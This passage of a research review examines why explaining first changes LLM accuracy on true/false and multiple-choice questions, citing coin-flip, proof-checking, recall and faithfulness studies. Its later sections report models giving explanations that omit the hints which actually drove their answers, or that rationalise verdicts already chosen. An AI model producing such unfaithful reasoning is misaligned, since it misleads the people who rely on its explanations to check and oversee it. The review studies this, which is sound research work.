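| GPT-3 (code-davinci-001) | 71.4% | 75.9% |
| LaMDA-137B | 72.4% | 73.5% |
| PaLM-540B | 88.2% | 91.2% |
| GPT-3 (code-davinci-002) | 99.0% | 99.5% |

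UL2 did no better than guessing with either method, and its direct answers scored 48.7%. Neither explaining nor voting helps a model that can't carry out the steps in an explanation.

A small error rate per step also adds up. Suppose a model updates the coin's state correctly with probability s each time, independently of its other updates. Two mistakes cancel out, so its accuracy after four people is ½ × (1 + (2s − 1)⁴). PaLM's 88.2% corresponds to an s of about 97%. At that rate, accuracy after 20 people would be 63%. If the mistakes were also independent from one sample to the next, a vote over 40 samples would remove nearly all of them. The vote raised accuracy by only three points, so PaLM probably made the same mistakes repeatedly on the same questions.

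Newer models still benefit from explaining on this task. *Chain of Draft* (2025) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 250 four-person questions. GPT-4o scored 73.2% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 85.2% when they answered directly, and both scored 100% when they explained first. GPT-4o's gain of 67 correct answers is far larger than chance would explain.

But these direct scores are also well above 50%, and PaLM-540B could solve the two-person version without explaining. *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (Kozachinskiy and Steifer, 2026) proves that a four-layer transformer can solve the general problem, called parity, for inputs of any length. Li and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion for long inputs when the network stores its numbers with a fixed number of bits. With four people there are only 16 possible patterns of flips, so a network could learn them all.

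The coin task is therefore evidence that these models had learned to solve the problem reliably in writing but not in one step. It does not show that a direct answer is impossible. Theoretical work offers a reason for the difference. *A Sharper Picture of Generalization in Transformers* (2026) proves a favourable bound on how well transformers learn parity when they write intermediate steps, and cites earlier work showing that parity is very hard to learn without them. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves that, in a simplified kind of transformer, the length of any explanation that solves parity must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input.

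### Explanations that a program can check as proofs

Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, designed true/false questions that let a program check each step of an explanation. Their program generates statements that link made-up categories, such as "every impus is a dumpus" and "every dumpus is not hot". It then places an individual in one category and generates a statement about that individual for the model to judge. Since impuses and dumpuses do not exist, the model cannot recall the answer and has to derive it from the prompt.

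The questions needed one, three or five deductions. Saparov and He found that InstructGPT (text-davinci-002) could guess nearly every verdict by checking whether the prompt mentioned the property in question, so they added a sentence that assigned the opposite property to an unrelated category. The model saw eight worked examples and then wrote an explanation and a verdict for each of 400 questions per condition.

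A program translated each sentence of the explanation into logic. It then checked whether the sentence followed from earlier ones, whether the model had skipped a deduction, and whether the sentence led towards the conclusion. A sentence that followed logically but did not lead towards the conclusion counted as misleading.

With invented categories and five deductions, 93.2% of the steps were strictly valid and 5.9% were invalid. Failed proofs usually first went wrong at a valid but misleading step, so the model could make individual deductions but was poor at choosing among them. In one example, it had to decide whether Alex, a zumpus, is hot. It correctly deduced that Alex is a dumpus and needed only the rule that dumpuses are not hot. Instead it used another true rule, that dumpuses are vumpuses, and continued until it ran out of rules. It then made one up, arrived back at zumpuses and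 concluded "Alex is feisty. True".

These errors affected the verdicts. Across the 48 experiments, accuracy on the verdicts was close to the share of explanations containing a valid proof, counting proofs with skipped steps as valid, as would be expected if the model derived its verdicts from the written steps. The experiments all used explanations, so they do not show how much better the model did than with direct answers. When the categories were real and the rules true, accuracy did not fall when the number of deductions rose from three to five, because the model used its own knowledge to skip steps. An explanation about real things can therefore combine calculation with recall, and the verdict alone does not show how much of each it contains.

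Saparov and He also tested whether more samples would help on the hardest questions, which had five deductions and listed the rules in the reverse of the order needed. They sampled 40 explanations for each of 100 questions, grouped those that expressed the same proof, and chose the proof with the highest total probability, adjusted for length. The share of valid proofs was 0.56, not significantly different from 0.545 with greedy decoding. With 100 questions the standard error is about 5 percentage points, so the test could have missed a modest gain. The method also differs from a majority vote on the verdict, which would pool different proofs that reach the same answer. But on the questions it got wrong, the model gave the incorrect proofs more probability than the correct one, which drawing more samples does not change.

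### Longer proofs and newer models

Whether a path joins two points in a network is one of the problems that, according to the theorems, a transformer cannot solve at once when the network is large. Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, reproduce scores for an older model, text-davinci-003, on yes/no questions of this kind:

| Method | Accuracy |
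|---|---|
| Direct answer, no worked examples | 63% |
| Explanation, no worked examples | 69% |
| Direct answer, with worked examples | 77% |
| Explanation, with worked examples | 77% |
| Vote over several explanations | 83% |

With worked examples, explaining added nothing, which seems to count against the computation view. However, these networks have so many links that most pairs of points are only one or two steps apart, and a model may well be able to do such short searches when answering directly.

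Rameshkumar and colleagues then built problems that require a much longer search, presenting them both as networks and as proofs in ordinary language. In the proof version, the model had to choose the next step, so a problem with two options resembles a two-answer question. DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's o3, both reasoning models, did well on short searches. Their accuracy began to collapse when they had to look somewhere between 10 and 64 steps ahead to tell which option was right, and it eventually fell to about the level of guessing.

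R1's explanations show one reason. In 15 of 20 examined cases where R1 wrongly reported that a network contained no path, it had overlooked a link that it needed and had mentioned earlier. The rest of its search was consistent with that mistake. R1 and o3-mini also tended to write less as the networks became harder, although they rarely reached their length limits. A model that can write more steps therefore won't necessarily write enough of them or get them right. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may get further before they fail.

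*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (Arkoudas and Batzoglou, 2026) tested 24 models on writing and checking proofs in a simple formal language, using a program to find the first real error in each proof. On one of the easier proof-writing tasks, GPT-4.1 scored 35%, DeepSeek 3.1 scored 49% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 94%. The leading models were often good at planning a proof but made mistakes in the individual steps, roughly the reverse of what Saparov and He found in 2022. The rules were more varied than theirs, which makes each step harder. Models often wrote steps that they rejected as invalid when shown the same inference on its own, so a model may recognise an error and still base a conclusion on it.

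### When the question needs a fact

One objection is that few everyday truth judgements resemble coin flips or invented categories. Judging whether a medicine is an antibiotic, for example, requires factual knowledge, and more computation can't supply a fact the model never learned.

The best reply is that many factual questions require combining several facts. One test in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* asks whether a sentence about sport is plausible, such as one saying that João Moutinho caught a pass in an American football championship. The model has to identify Moutinho as a soccer player, identify the championship's sport and compare the two. LaMDA-137B scored 59.5% when it answered directly and 85.8% when it explained first. It scored 61.6% when it wrote dots in place of the explanation, and 63.0% when it explained after giving its verdict.

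Answer-then-explain would fail even if explaining only brought up relevant knowledge, because facts written after the verdict cannot help the model reach it. The paper is therefore wrong to treat that failure as evidence that explaining does more. The sports scores are consistent with both recall and extra computation, because "Moutinho is a soccer player" is both a recalled fact and an intermediate result.

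Comparing two sports also takes little computation, with far fewer dependent steps than the thousands of operations in Brown-Cohen and colleagues' upper bounds. It is hard to argue that a large model could never answer such a question directly, and newer models usually can. In *Chain of Draft*, GPT-4o scored 90.0% on the sports questions without explaining and 95.9% with an explanation, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 90.6% to 93.2%. When the models wrote only brief notes, they scored 98.3% and 97.3%. Claude's notes averaged 14 tokens, against 189 for its full explanations, so a few intermediate results seem to be enough for these questions.

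If explaining helps by adding computation, the gain should grow with the number of dependent steps and disappear when there is only one. This pattern appears in arithmetic problems with open answers. PaLM-540B scored 94.1% on one-operation problems both with and without an explanation, but explaining raised its score on a set of multi-step problems from 42.2% to 94.7%. The gains are also concentrated in mathematics and logic, as the next section discusses, which supports the same view.

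Explaining should also help when the prompt already contains every relevant fact, as in the coin task, where better recall could not account for a gain. Changing an intermediate result in the explanation should change the verdict, whereas the verdict could stay the same if the explanation only justifies an answer the model was already likely to give. Explaining first should make no difference on questions that need only a single fact, so a consistent gain there would have to come from something other than extra computation.

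## The view that the gains come from recall and averaging

Explaining first also raises accuracy on questions that need only a single fact and seem to require no computation. On the recall view, a model has stored many facts in its parameters that it cannot state immediately. An explanation adds related names, dates and events to the text, which make the model more likely to recall the missing fact. It can then reach the verdict in one easy step.

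Recall also varies by chance from one sample to the next. One explanation may mention the date that settles whether a claim is true, while another leaves it out or gets it wrong, and a majority vote averages out this variation. If this view is right, explaining should help most with obscure facts that the model has stored, and very little with facts it never learned.

### Small gains outside mathematics and logic

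In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024) searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared explaining with answering directly. These papers contained 1,218 comparisons. Explaining raised scores by an average of 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as tracking a coin, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all other tasks, the average score was 56.8 with an explanation and 56.1 without.

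They also tested 14 models on 20 datasets themselves. Explaining raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on mathematics, from 73.3% to 77.5% on knowledge and from 74.8% to 75.7% on common sense. Much of the gain on knowledge came from calculation. On MMLU, a set of four-option exam questions in 57 subjects, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

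These results fit the computation view well and leave only a small gain on factual questions for recall to explain. But that gain may be larger than it looks. Ariel, Hadad and colleagues (2026), in *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought*, found that 16 of 20 published comparisons had no safeguard against written reasoning in the "direct" condition. When they told 29 open models to show no working, the models still answered at length a third of the time. For the most accurate of the 36 models they tested, the gain from explaining was 2.7 points when compared with direct answers it gave on request, and 16.0 points when compared with direct answers it was forced to give.

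Sprague and colleagues checked in their own tests that direct answers came early in the reply. The figures they collected from other papers had no such check, so those figures may understate the gains from explaining first. The understatement is probably larger for arithmetic, where models are more likely to write out their working, than for simple factual questions.

### The gain on StrategyQA

Sprague and colleagues list only one of their 20 datasets, StrategyQA, as true/false with no third option. When the prompt contained no worked examples, 11 of the 14 models scored higher on StrategyQA if they explained first, and the improvement was statistically significant for 10.

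| Model | Direct | One explanation | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 55.8% | 66.1% | +10.3 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 65.0% | 73.4% | +8.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.3% | 80.1% | +3.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 83.8% | 85.3% | +1.5 |
| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 82.2% | −2.3 |
| GPT-4o | 85.5% | 84.5% | −1.0 |
| Average of all 14 | 68.7% | 73.0% | +4.3 |

The six models that scored above 75% with direct answers gained 0.7 points on average, while the other eight gained 7.1. This is what we would expect under the recall view if stronger models can already recall most of the facts without help. Even with worked examples in the prompt, explaining first lowered GPT-4o mini's accuracy from 86.2% to 83.0%.

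Sprague and colleagues suggest another reason for the small gains. StrategyQA questions may take several steps, but each step is easy, so writing the steps down saves little work.

Explaining before answering still helped all three sizes of Qwen3 in Lei and colleagues' tests, so the gain has not disappeared in newer models. Almost all the direct replies contained only an answer, so hidden working cannot have shrunk those gains. The Qwen3 models also had more room to improve than GPT-4o, because they scored lower when answering directly.

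### Separating stored facts from recalled ones

A model may answer a question wrongly because it never stored the fact or because it failed to recall it. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) built a test to distinguish these causes. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, such as that the band Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk club, and wrote ten questions about each.

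To test whether a model had stored a fact, the researchers gave it the original Wikipedia text up to the point where the answer appears. The model had to either complete the sentence or answer a question about it, always without thinking first. They counted the fact as stored if, out of eight samples, more than half of the gradable answers to either task were right.

To test whether a model knew a fact, they asked it four questions without the Wikipedia text. Two asked where Oasis played its first gig, in different wordings, and two asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. They counted the model as knowing the fact only if it usually got all four right. They ran these questions with thinking on and off. If a model had no thinking mode, they instructed it to reason step by step instead of turning thinking on.

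The last two columns below give the percentage of facts a model did not know directly but did know with thinking. They follow from the published shares of facts in each category.

| Model | Facts stored | Stored and known directly | Recovered, if stored | Recovered, if not stored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 98.1% | 72.2% | 58% | 16% |
| GPT-5 | 95.3% | 61.6% | 64% | 17% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.1% | 56.6% | 50% | 13% |
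| GPT-5 mini | 82.8% | 43.5% | 52% | 19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 76.4% | 36.2% | 21% | 2% |

Across the models trained to think, thinking recovered 40–65% of the stored facts they could not recall directly, and under 20% of the facts they had not stored. These rates exclude facts that a model could recall directly but not after thinking, so the net benefit is somewhat smaller.

Thinking also helped most where direct recall was weakest. It raised Gemini 3 Pro's recall of stored facts by 20.1 points when the facts came from rarely visited Wikipedia pages and by 11.3 points when they came from popular ones.

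Thinking could improve such scores just by making the answers more varied. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer in all eight samples when it answers directly, but gets two of eight right when it thinks first. It is now right at least once, but still usually wrong. To check for this, Calderon and colleagues counted the questions a model got right at several thresholds, from at least one sample, through at least half, to nearly all. In the models trained to think, thinking raised the count at every threshold. More varied answers could explain why more questions had at least one right answer, but not why models got more questions right nearly every time.

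The Gemma 3 models showed the opposite pattern. With the step-by-step instruction, they answered more questions correctly at least once but fewer questions correctly on a consistent basis. Better recall may therefore depend on training a model to think, although the model families differ in other ways too.

These questions were all open-ended, which limits what they show about truth judgements. The claim "Oasis played its first gig at the Boardwalk" already contains the name that the model would otherwise have to recall. Calderon and colleagues also asked their questions in multiple-choice form, where a model only has to recognise the answer. Asking for the band instead of the club made the open-ended questions harder for nearly every model, but not the multiple-choice ones. So a model may judge a claim correctly even when it could not have produced the fact. The recovery rates above probably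 overstate what explaining would add on claims that state the relevant fact, and are a better guide to questions like those in StrategyQA, which leave out the needed facts.

### How text could help recall

Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, studied what makes an explanation help recall. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash on open questions, most of which need a single fact, from SimpleQA-Verified and EntityQuestions. In one experiment, they replaced the model's explanation with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated until it was as long as the original. Compared with direct answers, this meaningless text raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on SimpleQA-Verified and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less, so the length of the text mattered.

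They then tested whether recalled facts add anything further. Another model listed the facts in each explanation and removed any statement that gave away the answer. Gemini received the remaining facts in its prompt and answered with thinking off. It did better with these lists than with meaningless text of similar length.

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked Gemini who the tenth king of Nepal was. Its direct answer was wrong, but when it explained first, it listed all ten kings and reached the right name. They then deleted the statement about the tenth king and gave Gemini the rest of the list, and it answered correctly without thinking. When they replaced the list with meaningless text, it named the seventh king.

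This experiment resembles generated knowledge prompting, which also separates recalling facts from using them. Jung and colleagues found that this method clearly beat self-consistency only on CREAK, whose claims concern particular people and things. Such facts matter less in the other two test sets, which cover commonsense. The result fits the recall view, but the evidence is thin because it comes from one model and three test sets.

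Gekhman and colleagues conclude that recalled facts produce most of the benefit of thinking, but they mainly measure the chance that at least one of up to 100 sampled answers is right. Recalled facts seem to account for less of the benefit when only one answer is sampled. In that case, they report accuracies of 27.9% and 56.9% on the two sets with ordinary explanations. If these are comparable with the earlier figures, the meaningless text alone produced more than three quarters of the gain on both sets.

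That result is hard to explain by recall alone, because meaningless text adds computation but no information. Finding a single stored fact may take more computation than a direct answer allows. The result also differs from the 2022 experiments, in which LaMDA gained almost nothing from writing dots. Models trained to think may have learned to use such text.

When a model recalls facts by writing them down, it can also write false ones. On EntityQuestions, 71.1% of answers were right when every fact in the explanation was correct, compared with 32.2% when at least one was false. Hard questions inflate this difference because they produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues therefore also compared explanations of the same question, and found that those with a false fact still led to fewer right answers. However, they inferred this from the slope of a fitted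 line, which random error in the measured rates also lowers, so the harm done by the false facts themselves remains uncertain.

### Knowledge and reasoning models

Reasoning models already explain before they answer, but they may not do so in the way that best helps them recall facts. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, tested four of them on two sets of closed-book questions, which a model must answer from memory. Adding "think step-by-step" to the prompt raised accuracy by an average of 0.8 percentage points. GPT-5.2, for example, went from 90.8% to 91.5% on trivia questions. The same addition slightly lowered three of the four models' accuracy on competition mathematics. Ma and Hewitt infer that models trained on mathematics and code recall facts less well than they could.

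The extra instruction matters much less than the explanation. When Ma and Hewitt made three of the models skip their explanations, accuracy on the closed-book questions fell by 6.9 points on average.

They then trained one of the models, GPT-OSS-20B, by rewarding it for right answers to trivia questions. Its accuracy on StrategyQA rose from 71.5% to 74.5%, although the training contained no StrategyQA questions. The explanations became only slightly longer, and when the trained model corrected an earlier mistake, it often just stated the right answer sooner. The training evidently improved the model's access to stored facts, but better explanations seem unlikely to account for the gain.

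Across a wider range of models, the gains on factual questions are uneven. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* compared 30 models with and without thinking.

In that comparison, published in 2026, thinking raised accuracy for 18 of the 30. Changes ranged from a loss of 11.0 points to a gain of 17.3, with an average gain of 2.3 across all 30. Many of the losses arose because models more often declined to answer when thinking. The benefit was greatest on moderately hard questions and disappeared on the hardest, as one would expect if thinking helps a model find stored facts but cannot supply missing ones.

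Answering more questions can also inflate a model's gains from thinking. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* (2025) reports that Gemini 2.5 Flash declined more than 58% of questions in one test with thinking off, so part of its gain from thinking may come from attempting more questions. A model forced to choose between true and false can't decline, which is another reason to expect smaller gains there.

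### What a vote adds on factual questions

In *Does Self-Consistency Improve the Recall of Encyclopedic Knowledge?*, Hoshino, Honda and Zhang (2026) measured the gains from explaining and from voting separately for factual and symbolic questions. They split MMLU's subjects into these two groups, guided by whether the questions contained equals signs, and tested GPT-4o on both.

| Subjects | Direct | One explanation | Vote over 5 | Vote over 20 |
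|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | 85.56% | 87.12% | 87.85% | 88.04% |
| Symbolic | 75.45% | 90.38% | 91.32% | 91.94% |

On the factual subjects, explaining added 1.56 points and voting over 20 samples added another 0.92, so voting accounted for over a third of the total gain, compared with less than a tenth on the symbolic subjects. This supports the claim that averaging matters relatively more for facts, but only because explaining adds so little there. Voting removed about 7% of the errors that remained after one explanation on factual subjects and about 16% on symbolic ones, so random slips in calculation seem at least as easy to average out as random failures of recall.

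The division of subjects into factual and symbolic is rough. Statistics and electrical engineering count as factual, for instance, and business ethics as symbolic. MMLU questions have four options, so the gain from voting may be different for true/false judgements, which have two.

Hoshino and colleagues describe voting as a filter for unreliable explanations. One of their examples is a question about which stage of program planning includes a situation analysis. One explanation gives a plausible case for the stage of defining the program, and another gives an equally plausible case for the stage of planning it. In neither does the model recall a fact that settles the question. The samples vary, as the averaging account requires, but here they differ in which answer the model supports.

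Failures of recall cannot be purely random. If every explanation had a 40% chance of mentioning the decisive fact, and the model otherwise guessed between true and false, its success rate on every claim would be 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 70%. A majority vote over 21 explanations would raise that to about 97%. In practice, voting added less than six points for GPT-3 on CREAK and nothing on Com2Sense. Most failures must therefore recur on the same claims or bias the model towards the wrong verdict.

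Calderon and colleagues' results suggest the same thing. GPT-5 had stored 12.2% of the facts but did not know them even with thinking, which means that for each of these facts, at most half of its answers were right on at least one of the four questions. Sampling more explanations would help little with such facts.

### Is recall followed by a conclusion reasoning?

To answer whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model can recall when Aristotle lived and when laptops appeared, and then compare the dates. This is reasoning in the everyday sense, but the recall and computation views disagree about which part of it needs written text. On the recall view, a model given both dates in its prompt could answer without writing an explanation first.

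There is some evidence that explaining first helps models recall facts. In Lei and colleagues' tests, it helped on StrategyQA, where models had to supply the facts, but helped little or not at all on BoolQ, where the prompts seem to have included a passage with the answer. The two datasets differ in other ways, so a cleaner test would give a model the facts for StrategyQA questions and compare its accuracy with and without explaining first.

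Sprague and colleagues found the opposite in mathematics, where most of the improvement came from working through the solution. They had models write a plan for solving a problem, as a short computer program, and then either state the answer at once or work through the plan in writing. On many datasets, the plan alone brought only a small part of the gain. Comparing two dates requires no such work, although a model can still get an easy last step wrong. PaLM, for example, recalled the right facts about Prozac and the Great Depression but wrongly answered yes.

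The Nepal example also shows that a recalled fact can help without being a reason for the answer. The names of the other kings make the tenth king's name easier to produce, but they do not imply it. In the Albany example, by contrast, the two population figures are premises, and anyone who accepts them can work out the verdict. Both kinds of explanation can improve accuracy, but only the kind with premises helps a reader check the verdict.

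Evidence is mixed on whether multi-step questions gain more from thinking than single-fact questions do. *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet* reports that thinking improved GPT-5's accuracy by 21.3% on SimpleQA, a set of mostly single-fact questions, and by 50.3% on FRAMES, which requires combining facts. The larger gain on FRAMES favours the computation view, although recall also has more chances to fail when a question needs more facts. Gekhman and colleagues found no larger benefit for the complex questions in SimpleQA-Verified, but only about a tenth of its questions are complex, so they could have missed a real difference.

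### Gains on facts that were not stored

If thinking only helped models recall stored facts, they would recover none of the facts they had not stored. The OpenAI and Google thinking models in the table above recovered 13–19% of such facts, which needs another explanation. These rates are based on few cases, since GPT-5 recovered roughly 17 of about 100 unstored facts and Gemini 3 Pro about 6 of 40.

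Some of these facts may have been stored after all. The storage test rarely misses facts that a model can easily reach, since under 0.5% of facts were known directly but failed the test. But it could miss more of the hard-to-reach facts, which thinking is most likely to recover.

A model can also infer a fact from others it has stored. Calderon and colleagues give the example of a model that has learned that Oasis formed in Manchester and that the Boardwalk was a well-known Manchester club where new bands played. The model could correctly name the Boardwalk as the venue of Oasis's first gig without having stored that fact. Its answer would be partly inference and partly an educated guess, and the same process could equally lead to the wrong club.

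The possibility of inference also weakens the case for recall on stored facts. A model that has stored a fact has probably stored related ones too, so inference would also succeed more often on stored facts than on others. Calderon and colleagues acknowledge this but favour recall because their questions need no chain of deductions.

This kind of inference should help more with true/false judgements than with open questions. Knowing that Oasis formed in Manchester is enough to cast doubt on a claim that the band played its first gig in Tokyo, but not to name the club where it did play. An explanation that mentions the band's home city could therefore lead to the right verdict even when the model has never stored where the gig took place.

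## The view that explanations justify a verdict already favoured

On the justification view, a model often favours a verdict as soon as it has read a claim and then writes an explanation that fits, so the explanation reveals little about why the model gave that verdict. For example, a model judging a claim about Oasis's first gig may write that the band came from Manchester and conclude that the claim is false. The fact about Manchester may have led the model to that verdict, or the model may already have favoured "false" before it wrote the explanation.

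This view fits true/false judgements well because a model with only two possible verdicts usually leans towards one, and it is easy to write a plausible case for either. The strongest version of the view implies that explaining first never changes a verdict, which is hard to reconcile with the gains in accuracy. A weaker version holds that on many questions the verdict is fixed before the model explains it and would be the same whatever the explanation contained.

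### A case for every verdict

In *FLamE*, Zhou, Zhang and Tan (2023) gave GPT-3 a question together with a verdict and had it write an explanation. In their example, a sentence describes men playing frisbee in the woods, and the question is whether a group is playing, with three possible verdicts.

| Verdict supplied | GPT-3's explanation |
|---|---|
| True | "Men are playing a game of frisbee." |
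| False | "Frisbee is not a type of game." |
| Maybe | "The men might be playing a game." |

All three explanations are fluent, although the one for "false" relies on an untrue statement about frisbee. Zhou and colleagues also rated GPT-3's explanations for 20 such questions. The explanations contained the stock wording for the supplied verdict, such as "not know" for "maybe", in 95% of cases when the verdict was right and 75% when it was wrong. But even when the verdict was right, only 45% of the explanations logically supported it.

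The wording of an explanation can raise another model's accuracy by conveying a verdict rather than a reason. Zhou and colleagues trained a small classifier to use GPT-3's explanations, and it scored 84.3%, compared with 78.6% for the best method without explanations. When they changed the nouns and verbs so that the explanations were unrelated to the question, but kept the stock phrases, the classifier still gave the same answers.

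The frisbee example shows that a model can argue for any verdict it is given, but not that a model given no verdict has chosen one before it explains.

### Truth, support and influence

An explanation can be true, support the verdict, or produce the verdict, and it can have any of these properties without the others. It supports the verdict if a reader who accepted it would reach the same conclusion. It produces the verdict if the model would have answered differently without it. Researchers call an explanation faithful if it reflects what led the model to its answer.

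Two examples from Ye and Durrett show that whether an explanation is true is separate from whether it supports the model's answer. Asked whether George Atzerodt or Andrew Johnson was older, InstructGPT (text-davinci-001) correctly gave their birth years as 1835 and 1808, which support Johnson, but then answered Atzerodt. Asked how many chapters a certain manga has, the model said 64 in its explanation and answered 64. The answer followed from the explanation, but the explanation was false, because the prompt had given that number for a different manga.

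A reader can't tell from the two explanations whether either one produced the answer. InstructGPT might have chosen 64 before or while writing. To find out, a researcher has to change or remove the explanation and see whether the answer changes.

### Explaining before or after the answer

Moving the explanation after the answer is one such change. Ye and Durrett tested it on four models and three tasks, with 250 questions per task. None of the tasks has two possible answers. Two consist of open questions, either about an artificial set of facts or about several paragraphs that include misleading ones. In the third, entailment, the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The entailment scores were:

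| Model | Direct | Explain-then-answer | Answer-then-explain |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT | 44.0% | 39.3% | 43.4% |
| GPT-3 | 43.3% | 40.4% | 48.7% |
| InstructGPT | 56.8% | 41.8% | 59.4% |
| text-davinci-002 | 69.1% | 75.6% | 69.4% |

Explaining first helped only text-davinci-002 on this task. It helped all four models by 3 to 5 points on the questions about paragraphs. On the artificial questions, text-davinci-002 gained about 15 points, while OPT lost 10.9.

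The entailment gain for text-davinci-002 appears only when the explanation comes first. Both orders use worked examples with explanations, so those examples alone cannot account for the gain. The text the model wrote before answering must have changed some of its answers. This counts against the extreme justification view, but it does not show which answers depended on the text or whether the text helped by adding computation, bringing up facts or in some other way. The size of the gain is also uncertain, because the explain-then-answer score had a standard deviation of 7.6 points across three sets of worked examples.

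InstructGPT's loss of 15 points is just as hard to explain if its explanations only justified the answers it would have given directly. In that case, its accuracy would have stayed near 57%. Explaining first evidently moved it away from many correct answers.

Ye and Durrett also checked InstructGPT's explanations. They counted an explanation as factual if it agreed with the text in the prompt.

| Task and order | Answer right | Explanation factual | Explanation supports answer |
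|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial, explanation first | 58.4% | 72.8% | 64.8% |
| Artificial, answer first | 54.8% | 51.6% | 95.2% |
| Paragraphs, explanation first | 62.0% | 79.6% | 91.2% |
| Paragraphs, answer first | 54.0% | 69.2% | 82.0% |
| Entailment, answer first | 62.0% | not rated | 98.8% |

When InstructGPT answered the artificial questions before explaining, its explanations nearly always supported its answers, but about half the explanations were false. Explaining first made the explanations more accurate, but the answers often did not follow from them. The stronger text-davinci-002 showed the same trade-off on this task. On the questions about paragraphs, however, answering first made explanations both less accurate and less supportive of the answers.

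A justification written after the answer can still help someone check the answer. On the artificial questions, InstructGPT's explanations for wrong answers usually contained false statements. Ye and Durrett therefore had a program reject any answer whose explanation contradicted the prompt and move on to the model's next most probable answer. This raised accuracy from 52.4% to 74.8%. The method requires a reliable way to check the facts, and checking them was easy here because the prompt contained all of them.

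### Hints that explanations leave out

Researchers can also give a model a reason to favour an answer and check whether its explanation mentions that reason. In one test in *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A), then gave the model a new question whose right answer was not (A).

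Such hints towards wrong answers lowered accuracy by as much as 36%, averaged over 13 tasks. The explanations supported the wrong answers, sometimes by exploiting an ambiguity in the question, and did not mention the pattern. Without worked examples, explaining first could make models more susceptible to a hint than answering directly.

This is strong evidence for the justification view because the experimenters knew what had changed the answer. However, Turpin reports that the reasoning was often normal until a decisive mistake or caveat near the end, and takes this as a sign that the models planned ahead only to a limited extent.

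Reasoning models leave out hints they have used, too. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) reports that a 2025 evaluation by Chen and colleagues found that models revealed their use of a hint in less than 20% of samples. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports a much higher rate for 12 open reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Of the 10,506 cases where a model followed a misleading hint, it failed to acknowledge the hint anywhere in only 11.8%. The two rates come from different models and tests, so they do not show that models have become more likely to disclose hints.

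Young's results also differ between a reasoning model's long explanation and its separate reply to the user. More than half of the replies did not acknowledge the hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B acknowledged hints in 93.0% of its long explanations and none of its replies. The short justification that a user sees can therefore be much less faithful than the long explanation before it.

A model may acknowledge a hint without reporting how the hint affected its answer. For example, it may mention a professor's opinion and present its own argument as independent, even though its answer followed the professor's.

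### Cutting, corrupting and replacing explanations

In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) edited the explanations and left the questions unchanged. They tested a model with 175 billion parameters on eight multiple-choice tasks and sampled 100 explanations per question, most three to six sentences long.

In one test, researchers cut off each explanation after each sentence in turn and asked the model for its answer at that point. If the answer was already the same as the final one, the remaining sentences had probably not affected it. In another test, a second model inserted a mistake into one sentence, and the original model continued from there. For example, in one correct explanation, the original model calculated 24% of 30% as 7.2%. When the second model changed 24% to 20%, the original model got 6%, which was not among the options,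 and chose 4.67% instead of the correct 7.2%.

The table gives their summary score for each test. The score is 0 if the edits never change the answer and rises as they change it more often.

| Task | Cut short | Mistake added | Direct accuracy | Accuracy with explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra (AQuA) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic exam (LogiQA) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exam questions (MMLU) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
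| Common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 59% | 63% |
| Easy science (ARC) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

On easy science questions, the model almost always gave the same answer with or without its explanation, but on algebra the explanation changed the answer more than 60% of the time. Accuracy alone is a poor guide to how much explanations influence answers. On LogiQA, explanations changed many answers, but about as often for the worse as for the better, so accuracy rose by only one point.

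Lanham and colleagues also tested whether explanations might help for reasons unrelated to their meaning. When they replaced the explanation with rows of dots, accuracy did not rise on any task, so the extra tokens alone did not help this model. (Meaningless text did help Gemini 2.5 Flash recall facts in later tests by Gekhman and colleagues.) They also had another model reword the explanations, in case the exact phrasing carried hidden information, and accuracy barely changed.

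How much a model depends on its explanation varies with the model as well as the task. On seven of the eight tasks, explaining first changed a 13-billion-parameter model's answers more often than the 175-billion-parameter model's. Lanham and colleagues then used addition problems with 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers to control the difficulty. Explaining first changed answers more often on harder sums, and less often for larger models on the same sums. This suggests that an explanation matters most when the question is too hard for the model to answer directly but not too hard for it to work through in writing.

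### Finding the verdict before the explanation

Cox and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on two-answer questions. They tested five small models on whether a sentence contains an anachronism, whether a conclusion follows from some premises, whether an action is socially acceptable, and whether a sentence about sport is plausible.

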